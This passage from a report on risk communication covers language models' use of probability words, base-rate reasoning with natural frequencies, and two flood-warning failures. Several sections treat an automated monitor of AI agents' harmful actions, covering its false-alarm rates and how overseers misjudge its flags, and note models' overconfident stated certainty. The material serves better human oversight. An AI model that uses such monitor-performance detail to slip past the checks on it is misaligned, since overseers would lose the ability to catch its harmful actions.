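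For most other words, the models' numbers were slightly higher than people's. The human averages for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85 and the models' to about 96, a difference of about five points per word. If a model uses "unlikely" for a side effect with a 25% chance, a typical reader may take it to mean 20%. That gap is modest compared with the differences among people, whose individual readings of "unlikely" ranged from 0% to 80% in the experiment by Bodenberger and Thommes.

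The models differed more in how consistent they were. In another test, a model received a number, chose a word for it and then, in a separate query, turned that word back into a number. The average error was 4.5 points for GPT-5.5, 15 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 28 for Llama 3 8B. Always answering 50 would have given an average error of 25. Asking for an explanation made most models more consistent but confused a few. In several trials, gpt-oss-20b instead estimated the probability that anyone would type its prompt, and in one of these it put "almost certain" at 1%.

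Petridis and colleagues also describe earlier work by Belem and co-authors, who found that a model assigns a higher probability to the same phrase when it already rates the statement as true. The effect was much larger in models than in people. If an organisation uses one model to summarize another's warnings, the warnings could therefore become less accurate before any person reads them.

A model can interpret a probability word correctly and still use it inaccurately. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) prompted models to include probability phrases in their answers to test questions, then calculated which number for each phrase best predicted whether the answers were correct. When GPT-4o, a model from 2024, answered science questions, "almost certain" corresponded to 68%, compared with 92% in surveys of people, and "very likely" corresponded to 36%, compared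 with 85%.

The method behind these figures averaged the phrases when an answer contained several, and pulled similarly worded phrases towards the same value, so the figures are not simple success rates. It assigned "likely" a value of 0, which probably reflects sparse data. Duan and colleagues got a more reliable result by applying the human meanings directly. They scored each answer by how uncertain its wording would sound to people, then checked whether the answers that sounded surer were more often right. This was true in seven of eight combinations of model and question set. The exception was GPT-4o on school mathematics problems, where the score was 0.41, below the 0.5 expected by chance, so the answers that sounded surer were somewhat more likely to be wrong.

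The social setting also affects how models hedge. Ulmer and colleagues gave the same 250 trivia questions to six commercial models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and varied the role each model played. In a neutral setting, most models expressed uncertainty in words or numbers but not both, or not at all. When they answered as a citizen addressing a monarch, they almost always expressed it, often in both forms. How well the hedges matched the models' accuracy also changed drastically. An overseer who has learned how often a model is right when it says "probably" in one setting therefore can't assume the same rate in another.

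Steyvers and co-authors (2025), as summarized by Petridis and colleagues, found that people systematically overestimated the accuracy of language models' answers. Longer explanations raised people's confidence whether or not the answers were more accurate. A review by Steyvers and Peters adds that a model's internal probabilities are a more reliable guide than the confidence it states, which tends to be too high. Useful information about uncertainty can thus be lost when the model writes its answer, and again when readers mistake length for certainty. Changing "certainly" to "probably" will not help much if a long, confident explanation follows.

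### The case for words

Words have some advantages over numbers. Ulmer and colleagues point out that people can rarely compute precise probabilities, and that a vague word can honestly reflect a vague belief. "68%" suggests a calculation, even if none took place. A number from a language model is more likely to mislead, because readers may assume it comes from a measurement. Numbers are also harder to understand for people with weak numeracy. A writer in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, calls the official ICD 203 scale restrictive and cumbersome, and recalls debates over "likely" and "very likely" when the plain word would have been enough for the customer.

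Forecasters often prefer to express probabilities in words, while the people who receive their forecasts tend to prefer numbers. Bodenberger and Thommes cite research, including work by Dhami and Mandel, suggesting that forecasters like vague words because these protect their credibility when a forecast turns out wrong. An overseer therefore has reason to distrust vague words, since she cannot hold a system accountable for a forecast that no outcome could contradict.

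A range is a better remedy for false precision than a vague word. A forecaster who cannot decide between 60% and 75% can write "60% to 75%", and readers already treat round numbers as approximate. A more serious objection to numbers is that some readers have weak numeracy, but this favours words only if words help them. In the lottery experiment, people with low numeracy scores overvalued the long shots most, yet the average price was about the same whether the chance was described as "exceptionally unlikely" or "1%". Giving both the word and the number accommodates readers who want the gist and readers who need the figure.

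Replacing a number with a word also discards information, even when everyone agrees on the scale. Suppose the water company's system calls a batch of pumps "likely" to fail, in the US sense. Half have a 58% chance of failing and half have a 78% chance. A failure costs 100 and a replacement costs 70, so a pump is worth replacing when its chance of failing is above 70%. An engineer who sees the numbers replaces the riskier half at 70 each and leaves the others at an expected cost of 58, for an average of 64 per pump. An engineer who sees only "likely" can do no better than leave them all, at an average of 68, so her share of value used is zero for this batch.

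If a replacement cost 50 instead, both engineers would replace every pump, and nothing would be lost by giving them the word instead of the number. Rounding a probability to a word can change a decision only if someone's threshold for acting falls inside the range the word covers. A developer whose system has thousands of users cannot know all their thresholds, which is a strong reason to report the number.

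### What a rule on wording would need to fix

A rule for AI outputs should require a number in the same sentence as the probability word, because a table of definitions elsewhere helps readers only a little. That sentence should also state the event and the period. Pump 7's risk of failing within a day is 5%, which is "very unlikely" on the IPCC scale. Its risk of failing within thirty days is 79%, which is "likely" on both scales. A correct word for the wrong period would have misled the engineer as badly as the bare number did.

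A rule for probability words would have to set a single scale that gives each word a numerical range, so that "likely" means the same thing in two systems used by the same team. The ranges should not overlap, and systems should report probabilities below 1% as numbers only.

Readers also need to know what the probability refers to. When a language model writes "likely", the word may mean that the event will probably happen or that the model's answer is probably right. ICD 203 forbids analysts to put a likelihood and a level of confidence in the same sentence, and AI developers could adopt the same rule. The IPCC's experience suggests that defining the terms is not enough to keep likelihood and confidence distinct. *Confident, likely, or both?*, an analysis of three IPCC special reports, notes criticism that authors applied the terms inconsistently and that the distinctions between the two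 scales remain unclear.

Stacked hedges cause a similar problem. Kent observed that if "we believe" and "likely" each mean 75%, "we believe it is likely" literally means 75% of 75%, or about 56%, although writers almost never intend this. Duan and colleagues cite evidence that readers average such phrases instead of multiplying them. Using one probability phrase per claim would avoid the ambiguity.

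If a system already computes a probability, as the pump monitor does, ordinary software should choose the word, so that the same number always gets the same word. When the estimate comes from the language model, the developer should have to show how often statements marked "likely" turn out to be true, separately for each subject and setting, and check again after every update. Tests of how readers understand the wording should include rare, serious events as well as routine ones, because engineers who read "unlikely" correctly for a blocked filter may read it differently for a burst main.

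## Alarms for rare events and the use of natural frequencies

Developers usually describe a detector by the share of real events it catches and the share of harmless cases it flags by mistake. But an overseer who receives an alarm needs to know the chance that it is true, which also depends on the base rate, or how common the event is overall. When an event is rare, most alarms can be false even if both of the developer's rates are accurate and look excellent.

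### The mammogram example

*Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?* (Feufel, Keller and colleagues, 2023) uses a standard example from breast cancer screening. In a population where 1% of women have breast cancer, a mammogram is positive for 90% of the women who have it (sensitivity) and 9% of those who do not (false positive rate). A woman with a positive result wants to know how likely she is to have cancer, which is the positive predictive value, the share of positive results that are true.

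Bayes' rule gives the answer by dividing the probability of a true positive by the probability of any positive:

positive predictive value = (base rate × sensitivity) / (base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate)

With these figures, it is (0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.09), or 0.009 / 0.0981, which is about 9%. (The false positive rate is also 9%, but that is a coincidence.)

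The calculation is easier with natural frequencies, which are counts from one population. Of 1,000 women, 10 have breast cancer, and 9 of them test positive. Of the 990 without it, about 89 also test positive. So about 98 women test positive and 9 of them have cancer, which is again about 9%. The counts already include the base rate, so the reader only has to add 9 and 89 to get the total number of positive results.

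Other counts can mislead. "90 of 100 women with cancer test positive, and so do 9 of 100 women without it" describes the same test, but it treats the two groups as the same size, which leaves out the base rate. Someone who adds these counts will conclude that 90 of the 99 women who test positive have cancer.

### The same calculation for an AI monitor

Suppose a company uses an automated monitor to flag harmful actions by its AI agents, such as deleting a customer's records. Of every 100,000 actions, 10 are harmful. The monitor flags 90% of the harmful actions and 1% of the harmless ones, so it raises 9 true flags and about 1,000 false ones. About 1 in 112 flags is true, or 0.9%.

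An overseer who knows only that an alarm has a 90% detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate will probably think that a flag is about 90% likely to be right. She has confused the chance that a harmful action is flagged with the chance that a flagged action is harmful, which psychologists call the inverse fallacy. She might instead subtract one rate from the other and get 89%, or assume that a 1% false alarm rate means 99% of flags are right. All three answers are about a hundred times too high.

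People make such errors. In *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995) asked students to show their working on problems of this kind. When the problems gave the base rate and both error rates as percentages, only 16% of answers were correct. Another 23% were the sensitivity or a slight adjustment of it, and 7% came from subtracting the rates. The students knew the base rate, which the overseer in this example does not. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage also cite Eddy's 1982 report that 95 of 100 physicians put the chance of cancer after a positive mammogram at 70% to 80%, when the correct answer was 7.8%.

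If the overseer stops an agent at every flag, she will interrupt about 1,000 harmless actions to prevent 9 harmful ones. But she would also be wrong to ignore the flags, as people with too many false alarms tend to do, because a flagged action is still about 89 times as likely to be harmful as an average one. At five minutes per flag, reviewing all 1,009 would take 84 hours, or about nine hours for each harmful action found. That may be worth the time to save a database, but not to stop a rude email. The two error rates alone are not enough for her to decide how to handle the flags.

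Test results can make the problem harder to see. If the developer tests the monitor on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless actions, it will raise 900 true flags and 10 false ones, so about 99% of its flags will be true. The developer could report that figure honestly, yet more than 99% of the monitor's flags at the company would still be false. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage reserve the term "natural sampling" for counts that build up as cases occur, not experiments in which researchers fix the size of each group in advance, as in this test. A developer who reports the share of true flags should therefore also report what proportion of the test cases were harmful.

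### How much natural frequencies help

In the 1995 experiment, 60 students at the University of Salzburg each worked through 15 problems twice, a week apart and in different formats. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage counted an answer as correct only if both the result and the method were right. Students got 16% right with percentages and 46% with natural frequencies. When a shorter version of each problem supplied the overall share of positives, leaving only one division, these rates rose to 28% and 50%. Simpler arithmetic therefore explains some of the benefit of natural frequencies, but a large gap remained when the number of steps was the same.

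Physicians benefited too. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) report that 46% of physicians' answers to four diagnostic tasks were correct with natural frequencies.

Later studies usually found lower success rates. *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) cites a 2017 meta-analysis of 35 articles by McDowell and Jacobs, which put typical performance at 24% with natural frequencies and 4% with probabilities. Natural frequencies make people about six times as likely to succeed, but three-quarters still fail. Weber and colleagues found that some people convert the counts back into percentages and then struggle with the harder calculation. In *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning* (2009), a study of 342 college students, Chapman and Liu found that natural frequencies mainly helped those who were already good with numbers.

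Health professionals are also unreliable at interpreting test results, even though it is part of their job. *How well do health professionals interpret diagnostic information?* (Whiting, Davenport and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 24 studies. In the 13 that reported it, the share of professionals who correctly estimated the chance of disease from the base rate and error rates ranged from 0% to 61%. Most of those who were wrong after a positive result overestimated the chance. Five studies found that natural frequencies improved the estimates. The review did not formally assess the quality of the studies, because no accepted method existed for most of the designs. Professionals' ratings of their own understanding were a poor guide here too. Of 50 general practitioners, 13 said they understood sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value, but only one could define any of them in an interview.

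Confidence makes these errors harder to catch, because an overseer who is sure of a wrong reading has no reason to check it. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* (Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel, 2026) reports a study in which 30 physicians and 56 students solved eight diagnostic problems stated in percentages and rated how certain they were of each answer. Depending on the problem, 65% to 93% of answers were wrong. Each answer was scored from −4 (wrong and very certain) to 4 (right and very certain). Physicians averaged −0.55 and students −0.83, a difference that was not statistically significant. Specialists and senior physicians averaged −0.15, significantly better than junior doctors at −1.24, but the groups had only 19 and 11 members. Even the specialists and senior physicians got about 71% of their answers wrong, and their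 negative average means that their wrong answers, weighted by certainty, slightly outweighed their right ones. An organisation therefore cannot count on seniority to make up for a confusing display.

### Whether better understanding changes decisions

Most of these studies tested arithmetic, but *Presentation of Diagnostic Information to Doctors May Change Their Interpretation* (Ben-Shlomo, Collin and colleagues, 2015) also asked doctors what they would do. In a randomized trial on a British website for doctors, 874 participants considered a patient who had a 50% chance of a fictitious disease called Green syndrome. A positive result on a new blood test, with 60% sensitivity and a 10% false positive rate, raised the chance to 86%. Doctors could treat the patient with a costly drug that had side effects, leave her untreated, or order a brain biopsy.

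All the doctors saw a short text with the error rates, and three of the four groups also saw a diagram. One was a nomogram, on which the reader draws a line between scales. Another was a plot showing the new probability for each old one. The third was a tree of natural frequencies for 1,000 similar patients.

| What doctors saw | Correct probability | Would treat |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 12% | 56% |
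| Text and nomogram | 26% | 58% |
| Text and probability plot | 40% | 65% |
| Text and frequency tree | 35% | 64% |

The plot and the tree roughly tripled the share of correct answers. They also made doctors somewhat more willing to treat, although the increase for the tree could have been due to chance. When Ben-Shlomo and colleagues adjusted for the probability each doctor had estimated, the plot's effect on treatment disappeared and the tree's shrank. This suggests that the displays changed decisions mainly by changing doctors' probability estimates.

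The trial does not show that the decisions were better, because there was no agreed right choice for this patient. It also involved a common condition, for which a positive result was strong evidence, so a clearer display encouraged action. With a rare event, a clearer display should make people slower to act on an alarm.

Natural frequencies are often not enough, and one result helps to explain why. In the group with the tree, 84% of doctors correctly identified that 300 patients with the disease had a positive test, but only 35% gave the right probability, which required adding the 50 false positives and dividing 300 by 350. Most doctors could read the counts, but many could not, or did not, finish the calculation.

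### Speed and training

An overseer also has to work quickly. In *Natural frequency trees improve diagnostic efficiency in Bayesian reasoning*, Binder, Krauss and colleagues (2021) timed 111 medical students on four problems, each in a different format.

| Format | Correct answers | Median time for a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Percentages in text | 6% | 9 min 59 s |
| Percentages in a tree | 22% | 5 min 47 s |
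| Natural frequencies in text | 42% | 4 min 13 s |
| Natural frequencies in a tree | 60% | 2 min 55 s |

The ten-minute figure is rough because only about seven students got that version right. But even the best format took nearly three minutes, and 40% of students answered it incorrectly. Binder and colleagues note that a German family doctor has about five minutes for a whole consultation.

Training helps, at least at first. Feufel and colleagues tested 577 medical students before and immediately after an hour's lesson on turning percentages into natural frequencies. Before the lesson, about a third solved a problem in percentages and 68% solved one in natural frequencies. Afterwards, the figures were 64% and 89%. The percentage and natural-frequency problems were also about different subjects, one about poisonous mushrooms and the other about members of a choir, which may explain part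 of the gap between formats.

Such gains may not last. Steckelberg, Balgenorth and colleagues (2004), in *Explaining computation of predictive values*, taught 184 students without statistical training to use either a frequency tree or a two-by-two table, which worked equally well. About 58% solved at least four of five problems during the session, with the instructions in front of them. Four weeks later, without the instructions, only about 26% of those who returned could do so. A company that trains its overseers once a year should therefore put the counts on the screen rather than expect overseers to remember the method.

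### Why the format works

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage explain the benefit partly by evolution. For most of human history, they argue, people learned about risks by meeting cases one at a time, and percentages are a recent invention. They imagine a doctor in a society without writing who has seen 1,000 people. Ten had a disease, and 8 of those showed a symptom, as did 95 of the people without it. When a new patient has the symptom, the doctor needs only the numbers 8 and 95 to see that about 8 in 103 such patients have the disease. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage also argue, more simply and without relying on evolution, that natural frequencies require fewer steps and use whole numbers.

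Supporters of the rival "nested sets" account think the format helps because it shows which groups lie inside others. The women with cancer who test positive are part of the group of all women who test positive, and percentages hide this. On this view, any display that makes the groups visible should help, and people reach the answer by deliberate reasoning, without any special ability to process counts.

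Sirota, Juanchich and Hagmayer, in *Ecological rationality or nested sets?*, tested the two accounts by comparing people who differ in how much they tend to reflect. If the mind handles counts automatically, more reflective people should have little advantage, but if the task takes deliberate reasoning, they should do better. They did, and Hefter and colleagues report the same result from other studies. This is only weak evidence for nested sets, because reflective people do better on many kinds of word problem.

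Girotto and Gonzalez (2001) ran a more direct test. They kept the groups but described the same numbers as chances for a single person, such as "10 chances in 1,000", and people did about as well as with natural frequencies. This result is hard to explain if the benefit depends on counting real cases. Brase (2008) also found that chances grouped this way helped, but natural frequencies helped more. Clear groups therefore seem to account for most of the benefit, and counts of actual cases may add a little.

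The dispute matters for oversight because, if understanding natural frequencies takes deliberate reasoning, a tired overseer with other alarms waiting may lose much of their benefit. The students in Salzburg and Munich had unlimited time for each problem, so their results may overstate how well the format would work in a control room.

### Letting the system do the arithmetic

*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that natural frequencies still require some mental calculation. Software could do this calculation and display the positive predictive value. An overseer who read "About 1 in 112 flags is a harmful action" on the monitor's screen would not have to combine any rates. The developer should use plain words like these because the technical term is itself confusing. In one study reviewed by Whiting and colleagues, 76% of participants understood sensitivity but only 61% understood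 positive predictive value.

A positive predictive value does not measure how many events a detector misses. *Knowledge translation of prediction rules* (Hemming and Taljaard, 2021) gives the example of a score that doctors use to predict serious complications in patients who have fainted. About 36 of every 1,000 patients have a complication. At one threshold, the score labels 460 patients "at risk" and misses about 2 of the 36. At a higher threshold, it labels only 119 and misses 12. The positive predictive value, which is the share of "at risk" patients who have a complication, rises from about 7% to about 20%. A doctor who saw only that figure would prefer the higher threshold, even though it misses about six times as many patients with complications.

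Hemming and Taljaard recommend giving results as natural frequencies, with a diagram of 1,000 people when the score has a fixed threshold. For the AI monitor, a short version could read: "Of 100,000 actions, about 10 are harmful. The monitor flags 9 of them and about 1,000 harmless actions. About 1 flag in 112 is correct." The overseer then doesn't have to calculate how often a flag is correct, and she can also see how many harmful actions the monitor misses and how rare such actions are.

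A search of PubMed and arXiv found no study that tested this proposal by giving clinicians an AI system's results as natural frequencies. The closest was *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy*, a randomized experiment with three invented lung cancer patients. It varied whether clinicians saw a machine-learning prognosis as an absolute estimate, a comparison with a reference, or both. The case for using natural frequencies with AI alarms therefore rests on research into ordinary diagnostic tests and textbook problems.

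### When the base rate changes

A positive predictive value holds only for the place where it was measured. The Robert Koch Institute, Germany's public health agency, illustrated this with a rapid COVID-19 test, an example Hefter and colleagues repeat. The test had 80% sensitivity and a 2% false positive rate. Only 2% of positive results were true when 5 in 10,000 people had the virus, compared with 82% when 1,000 in 10,000 had it.

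The AI monitor's results vary just as much, even though the table keeps its error rates at 90% and 1% and changes only how common harmful actions are.

| Harmful actions per 100,000 | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 100 | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 990 | 48% |

The developer might calculate that 1 in 112 flags is true at a company where 10 in 100,000 actions are harmful, then build that figure into the product. At a customer where 1,000 in 100,000 actions are harmful, nearly half of the flags will be true, but an overseer who trusts the displayed figure will dismiss them.

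A likelihood ratio would avoid this problem because it does not depend on the base rate. It is the sensitivity divided by the false positive rate, and for this monitor it is 90. The overseer multiplies the odds of harm before the flag by 90 to get the odds after it, and so would still need to know the local base rate. People also find likelihood ratios harder to use than natural frequencies. In *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, a preregistered trial with 329 students, 22% calculated the predictive value correctly from likelihood ratios and 36% from natural frequencies. The difference was not significant among the psychology students.

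It is better for overseers at each site to record whether each flag was true. The screen can then show "9 of the last 1,009 flags were harmful", and nobody has to estimate a base rate. With so few true flags, the long-run share could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4% to 1.7%, but even 1.7% is far below the 90% that an overseer might otherwise assume.

Reviewing flagged actions will not show how many harmful actions the monitor misses. In the example, one harmful action is among almost 99,000 unflagged ones, and a random check of 1,000 of them would have about a 1% chance of finding it. The company would do better to run known harmful actions through the monitor in a safe test environment and count how many it flags.

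Past counts can also go out of date, for example when the company installs a new version of its agents. If harmful actions rose from 10 to 100 per 100,000, the number of flags would rise only from 1,009 to 1,089. An increase in the false alarm rate from 1% to 1.08% would produce the same total, so the overseer could not tell from the total whether the agents had become more dangerous. She could find out by reviewing 200 of the new flags. About 2 would be true if only the false alarm rate had changed, and about 17 if harmful actions had become more common.

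## Warnings that are right but not acted on

An overseer may know how likely an alarm is to be true and still do too little about it. Floods help explain why, because officials usually investigate afterwards what forecasters issued, who received it and how the recipients responded. In the two floods described here, people misread forecasts, but the forecasts also left out important information, and in one case the emergency services were badly prepared.

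### Grand Forks, 1997

The Red River of the North flows between Grand Forks, North Dakota, and East Grand Forks, Minnesota. In an outlook issued on 28 February 1997, the US National Weather Service expected the spring flood to peak at 47.5 feet if no more rain or snow fell and at 49 feet (about 15 metres) if a normal amount fell. The record, set in 1979, was 48.8 feet.

The outlook went to emergency managers and local officials, and to the public through the media. According to the National Research Council's *Communicating Uncertainties in Weather and Climate Information* (2003), city officials added a three-foot margin to the higher figure and prepared for 52 feet. The river broke through the dikes on 18 April and crested four days later at about 54.4 feet. The flood caused about $3.6 billion of damage in the two cities.

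The 49-foot figure was roughly a median, so the river had about an even chance of rising higher, but few people read it that way. The National Weather Service's *Service Delivery* reports on a survey team's interviews with forecast users after the flood. Many had taken the two outlook figures as a minimum and a maximum. Some had treated a forecast crest as a level the river would not exceed, and others had treated it as a certainty. People who did allow for error put it at anything from one to six feet, according to extracts from an analysis by the policy researcher Roger Pielke, reprinted in Oceanography in the 21st Century's *El Niño Policy Issues*.

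Past experience made the 49-foot forecast look more precise than it was. The 1979 forecast had also been 49 feet, and it had come within 0.2 feet of the crest. In 1997, forecasters repeated the figure for weeks. They kept repeating it after a blizzard in early April, before they had assessed the storm's effects, so people could conclude that the extra snow made no difference. Many residents also found the figure reassuring because it was barely above a flood the city had survived.

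Forecasters could have estimated the uncertainty from their own records. Earlier forecasts for East Grand Forks had been wrong by about 10%, or 4.9 feet on a forecast of 49. If errors followed a bell curve centred on 49 feet with a standard deviation of 4.9 feet, the chance of a crest above 52 feet was about 27%. This is a rough calculation from a short record, but "about a one in four chance that the river will top the planned dikes" would have given officials a basis for a decision. A simple margin of error would have been less useful. Someone who read "49 feet, plus or minus 10%" as a firm limit would have built to 53.9 feet, and the river would still have overtopped the dikes.

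Grand Forks comes close to meeting the working test for an oversight failure. Officials had the authority to raise the dikes and seven weeks to do it. The National Research Council's *Completing the Forecast* (2006) quotes the city engineer, Ken Vein, as saying afterwards that with proper notice the city could have protected itself to almost any height. This may be optimistic, since he said it when many people were blaming the forecasters. The outlook's wording implied that 49 feet was not a ceiling, and experienced readers missed this. But the outlook was incomplete because it gave no indication of how far the river might exceed 49 feet, and no reader could have worked that out from it.

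Forecasters eventually raised the figure in steps, to 50 feet on 14 April, 52 on 17 April and 54 on 18 April. Each increase encouraged crews to add "just one more foot" to the emergency levees, until it was too late to move resources to critical buildings or higher neighbourhoods. Forecasters raised the figure because they had realized that their rating curve, which converts flow into river height, was unreliable near the record. Their estimate of how much water was coming had not changed. The National Weather Service's *Forecasting Methodology* notes that the US Army Corps of Engineers already had a curve extending to higher levels, drawn up for a project it never built.

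Asking people what they wanted would not have settled how to present the forecast. Some users told the survey team they wanted a range, others wanted a single best estimate, and some wanted a range but said they would use only its highest value. One of the plainest and most effective statements came at a press conference in Washington in March, when a Weather Service representative promised "more water than you've ever seen before". Sales of federal flood insurance in the area rose sharply.

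### The Ahr valley, 2021

In July 2021, a flood killed 135 people in the German state of Rhineland-Palatinate, nearly all of them in the valley of the river Ahr. Germany's weather service had announced extremely heavy rain on 12 and 13 July, with up to 200 litres per square metre in a few hours. Neitzer (2025) reports in *Einsatzleitung bei Hochwasser* that on 14 July a state coordinating group sent an urgent warning to all 36 districts and independent cities.

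The river's usual level at the village of Altenahr is 0.75 metres, and the highest since measurements began in 1946 had been 3.71 metres, in 2016. *Hochwasser im Juli 2021* (Berkler, Bettmann and colleagues, 2022) records that the state environment agency published ten forecasts for Altenahr on 14 July 2021, with predicted peaks ranging from 2.25 metres in the morning to 7.07 metres late in the evening. The table lists the main forecasts beside the district's actions, which are taken from *Ergebnis der Ermittlungen der Staatsanwaltschaft Koblenz im Zusammenhang mit der Flutkatastrophe* (Ministerium der Justiz Rheinland-Pfalz, 2024), the state justice minister's report on the prosecutors' findings.

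| Time on 14 July | Forecast or warning from the agency | What the district did |
|---|---|---|
| 11:17 | Red warning, for a flood larger than a 20-year event | Issued its first public warning at 14:34 |
| 15:26 | Peak of 5.19 m at Altenahr | Paged its crisis team at about the same time |
| 17:17 | Purple warning, the highest level | Crisis team took command at 17:40 |
| 18:25 | Peak lowered to 4.06 m | Advised people at 19:35 to avoid ground-floor flats |
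| 20:43 | Peak raised to 6.92 m | Recognized the danger to the lower valley from about 21:00 |
| 22:24 | Peak raised to 7.07 m | Advised people at 23:09 to leave a strip 50 m wide on each bank |

The river peaked at about 2:00 the next morning, at roughly 10 metres. Debris had blocked the bridges, which held water back and then released it in surges as they collapsed. Berkler and colleagues estimate that the peak at Altenahr would otherwise have been two to three metres lower, close to the evening forecasts. The agency's model could not calculate these effects.

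The crisis team had expected an ordinary storm it could control. It planned to pump out cellars, lay sandbags and have residents move their cars. Some of the information it received was hard to interpret. The district's control room got automatic e-mails with graphs of the expected water level. The curve in the 15:26 e-mail had a gap where the peak should have been, because the agency had no rating curve for such heights. The next e-mail, three hours later, had a complete curve with a lower peak, which looked like good news. The peak was lower partly because less rain was now forecast, but also because a gauge upstream had failed.

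As in Grand Forks, the forecasts did not show how uncertain they were. At 14:00, the agency had 20 equally likely rainfall forecasts, and the river peaks calculated from them differed by more than 3.5 metres, but the public graph showed a single dotted line, labelled as an estimate. The agency has since decided to show a band of uncertainty.

The district had other problems that better graphs would not have solved. Its crisis team had no administrative staff and no duty roster, so chance determined who turned up. Mobile reception in the team's rooms was poor, and most emergency calls went to a control centre in Koblenz. The district's chief administrator, who had overall responsibility, was with the team for only about an hour. The team declared the highest alarm level at about 22:00 but took more than an hour to warn the public. According to the prosecutors, the team never had an accurate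 overall picture when it mattered.

The prosecutors dropped the case in April 2024. They found that no forecast had predicted a flash flood of this kind, and that a general evacuation that morning would not have been justified. A clear call to evacuate was urgently needed from 21:00, but their expert thought that by then it was too late for a mass evacuation to succeed. The findings leave open whether better warnings would have helped, because the prosecutors could bring charges only if they could prove with near certainty that specific people would have lived. A reduction in risk was not enough for charges, but it is what matters for a review of oversight, and the same expert thought that a sound command system would have improved people's chances.

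The Ahr flood therefore only partly meets the working test. The afternoon forecasts contained information that could have prompted earlier preparation, but their form obscured it. The forecasts also underestimated the flood, and the people receiving them were not organised to respond quickly. The wording of the warnings and the officials were each only part of the cause.

### What a warning needs to contain

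Researchers who study warnings generally want a message to describe the hazard, its likely consequences, the people affected and what those people should do. The purple warning for the Ahr, sent to phones at 17:17 through the KATWARN app, was a standard text that touched on all four. It described the flood danger as very great, with flash floods expected within 24 hours along the Ahr and its tributaries. It mentioned possible landslides and traffic disruption, and advised people to avoid cellars, underground garages and low ground, to secure buildings near the river against water and to follow the news.

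This text listed the consequences of a bad storm but did not mention water entering homes or danger to life. It did not distinguish houses on the riverbank from those on the hillside. The advice to secure buildings could have led people with riverside property towards the water. The prosecutors found that some residents had gone to their cellars or garages to save belongings and died there.

From 15:26 onwards, the agency could have warned that the river at Altenahr would probably rise higher than at any time since measurements began. This would have remained true all evening, even as the predicted height changed by three metres, because every forecast was above the 2016 record, including the one the agency lowered at 18:25. In Grand Forks, however, a forecast just above the record reassured people, so forecasters should also say how far above the record the water might rise.

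*Performance of the flood warning system in Germany in July 2021* (Thieken, Bubeck and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 1,315 people. In Rhineland-Palatinate, 29% of respondents had received no warning. Among those who had, more than 40% did not know how to protect themselves and their homes. An Ahrweiler bookseller interviewed in AP's *Residents say flood-hit German towns got little warning* (2021) knew a flood was coming, but said nobody had told him how bad it would be.

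Even a complete message will not persuade everyone. Fire crews reported residents who stood ankle-deep in water and still refused to leave. Some people who died had received a warning in person. Others were asleep or could not easily move.

### Whether people can use probabilities in a forecast

Forecasters often leave out probabilities because they fear that the public will misunderstand them or put off acting. The National Research Council's 2006 report describes the dilemma for tornadoes and flash floods. People respond best to clear, consistent messages with specific instructions, and talk of uncertainty might delay them. But many have also lived through false alarms, so they guess for themselves how uncertain a warning is, and their guesses may be far off.

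Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc tested the effect of adding probabilities to weather forecasts in three experiments, published in 2012 as *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error*. Participants played a road maintenance manager deciding each day whether to salt the roads. Salting cost $1,000, and failing to salt before a freeze brought a $6,000 penalty, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing exceeded 1,000/6,000, or about 17%. Some participants saw only the forecast overnight low. Others also saw a numerical estimate of uncertainty, or advice on whether to salt, which worked like an ordinary weather warning.

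As in the earlier example of salting a car park, the forecast low alone did not show how likely a freeze was. Participants who saw uncertainty estimates salted more often when they should have, salted less often when they did not need to, and trusted the forecasts more. When Joslyn and LeClerc made the forecasts less accurate, participants with conventional forecasts became reluctant to act, but those who saw the uncertainty estimates were less affected. Someone who has seen "30% chance of freezing" has less reason to feel misled when it doesn't freeze.

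Participants in these experiments had clear costs and could practise over many simulated days. A district official facing the worst flood in living memory has neither advantage. Still, wider evidence agrees with their results. *Communicating Probability Information in Weather Forecasts* (Ripberger et al., 2022) began a "living" systematic review, which researchers update as new studies appear, of how probabilities affect protective decisions. It concludes that average people can understand and use probabilities, and that their decisions generally improve, provided the probabilities are presented well. The errors people make with percentages and alarm rates show why presentation matters.

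Users start to act at different probabilities, which is a reason to give them numbers instead of words or yes-or-no warnings. *Promoting the use of probabilistic weather forecasts* (Fundel, Fleischhut and colleagues, 2019) cites a study that asked German emergency managers how likely a storm would have to be before they began to prepare. About 30% chose a probability of 50%, and about 35% chose 70%. If the weather service issues a yes-or-no warning at 60%, it will be too late for the first group and too early for the second. At the time, these managers received yes-or-no warnings at short range, and earlier notices that used words such as "likely" and "may".

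### Forecasts from AI weather models

AI models now supply many of the forecasts that meteorologists consult. In 2025, Google DeepMind began sharing an experimental cyclone model with the US National Hurricane Center. The model produces 50 possible scenarios for a storm, up to 15 days ahead. That December, the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration began operating its own AI-driven global models, including a system that combines AI and conventional forecasts.

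The Hurricane Center treats such output as guidance. Its specialists compare the models and issue one official forecast, and they sometimes name an AI model in the accompanying technical discussion. Most of the public sees only the forecast cone, a map of where the storm's centre may go. The agency sizes the cone to contain about two-thirds of its own forecast errors from the previous five years. Whichever models the forecasters used, the cone therefore shows how far off the forecast may be, information that was missing at Grand Forks. But it does not show who is in danger, because wind, rain and storm surge can reach far beyond it, and the storm's centre sometimes leaves it.

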